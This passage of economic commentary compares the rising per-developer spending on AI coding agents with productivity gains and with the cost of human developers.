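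Cost could become more important if usage keeps growing. Between July 2025 and April 2026, the company's spending per developer rose about 20-fold, from $42 a month, while pull requests per developer rose only 1.7-fold. Another 20-fold rise would bring that spending to about $17,000 a month, close to what a developer costs at Ord's rate. OpenAI's median researcher already uses about $600 worth of AI computing a day. At that level of spending, an employer would have to weigh paying for more agent use against paying for more human work.
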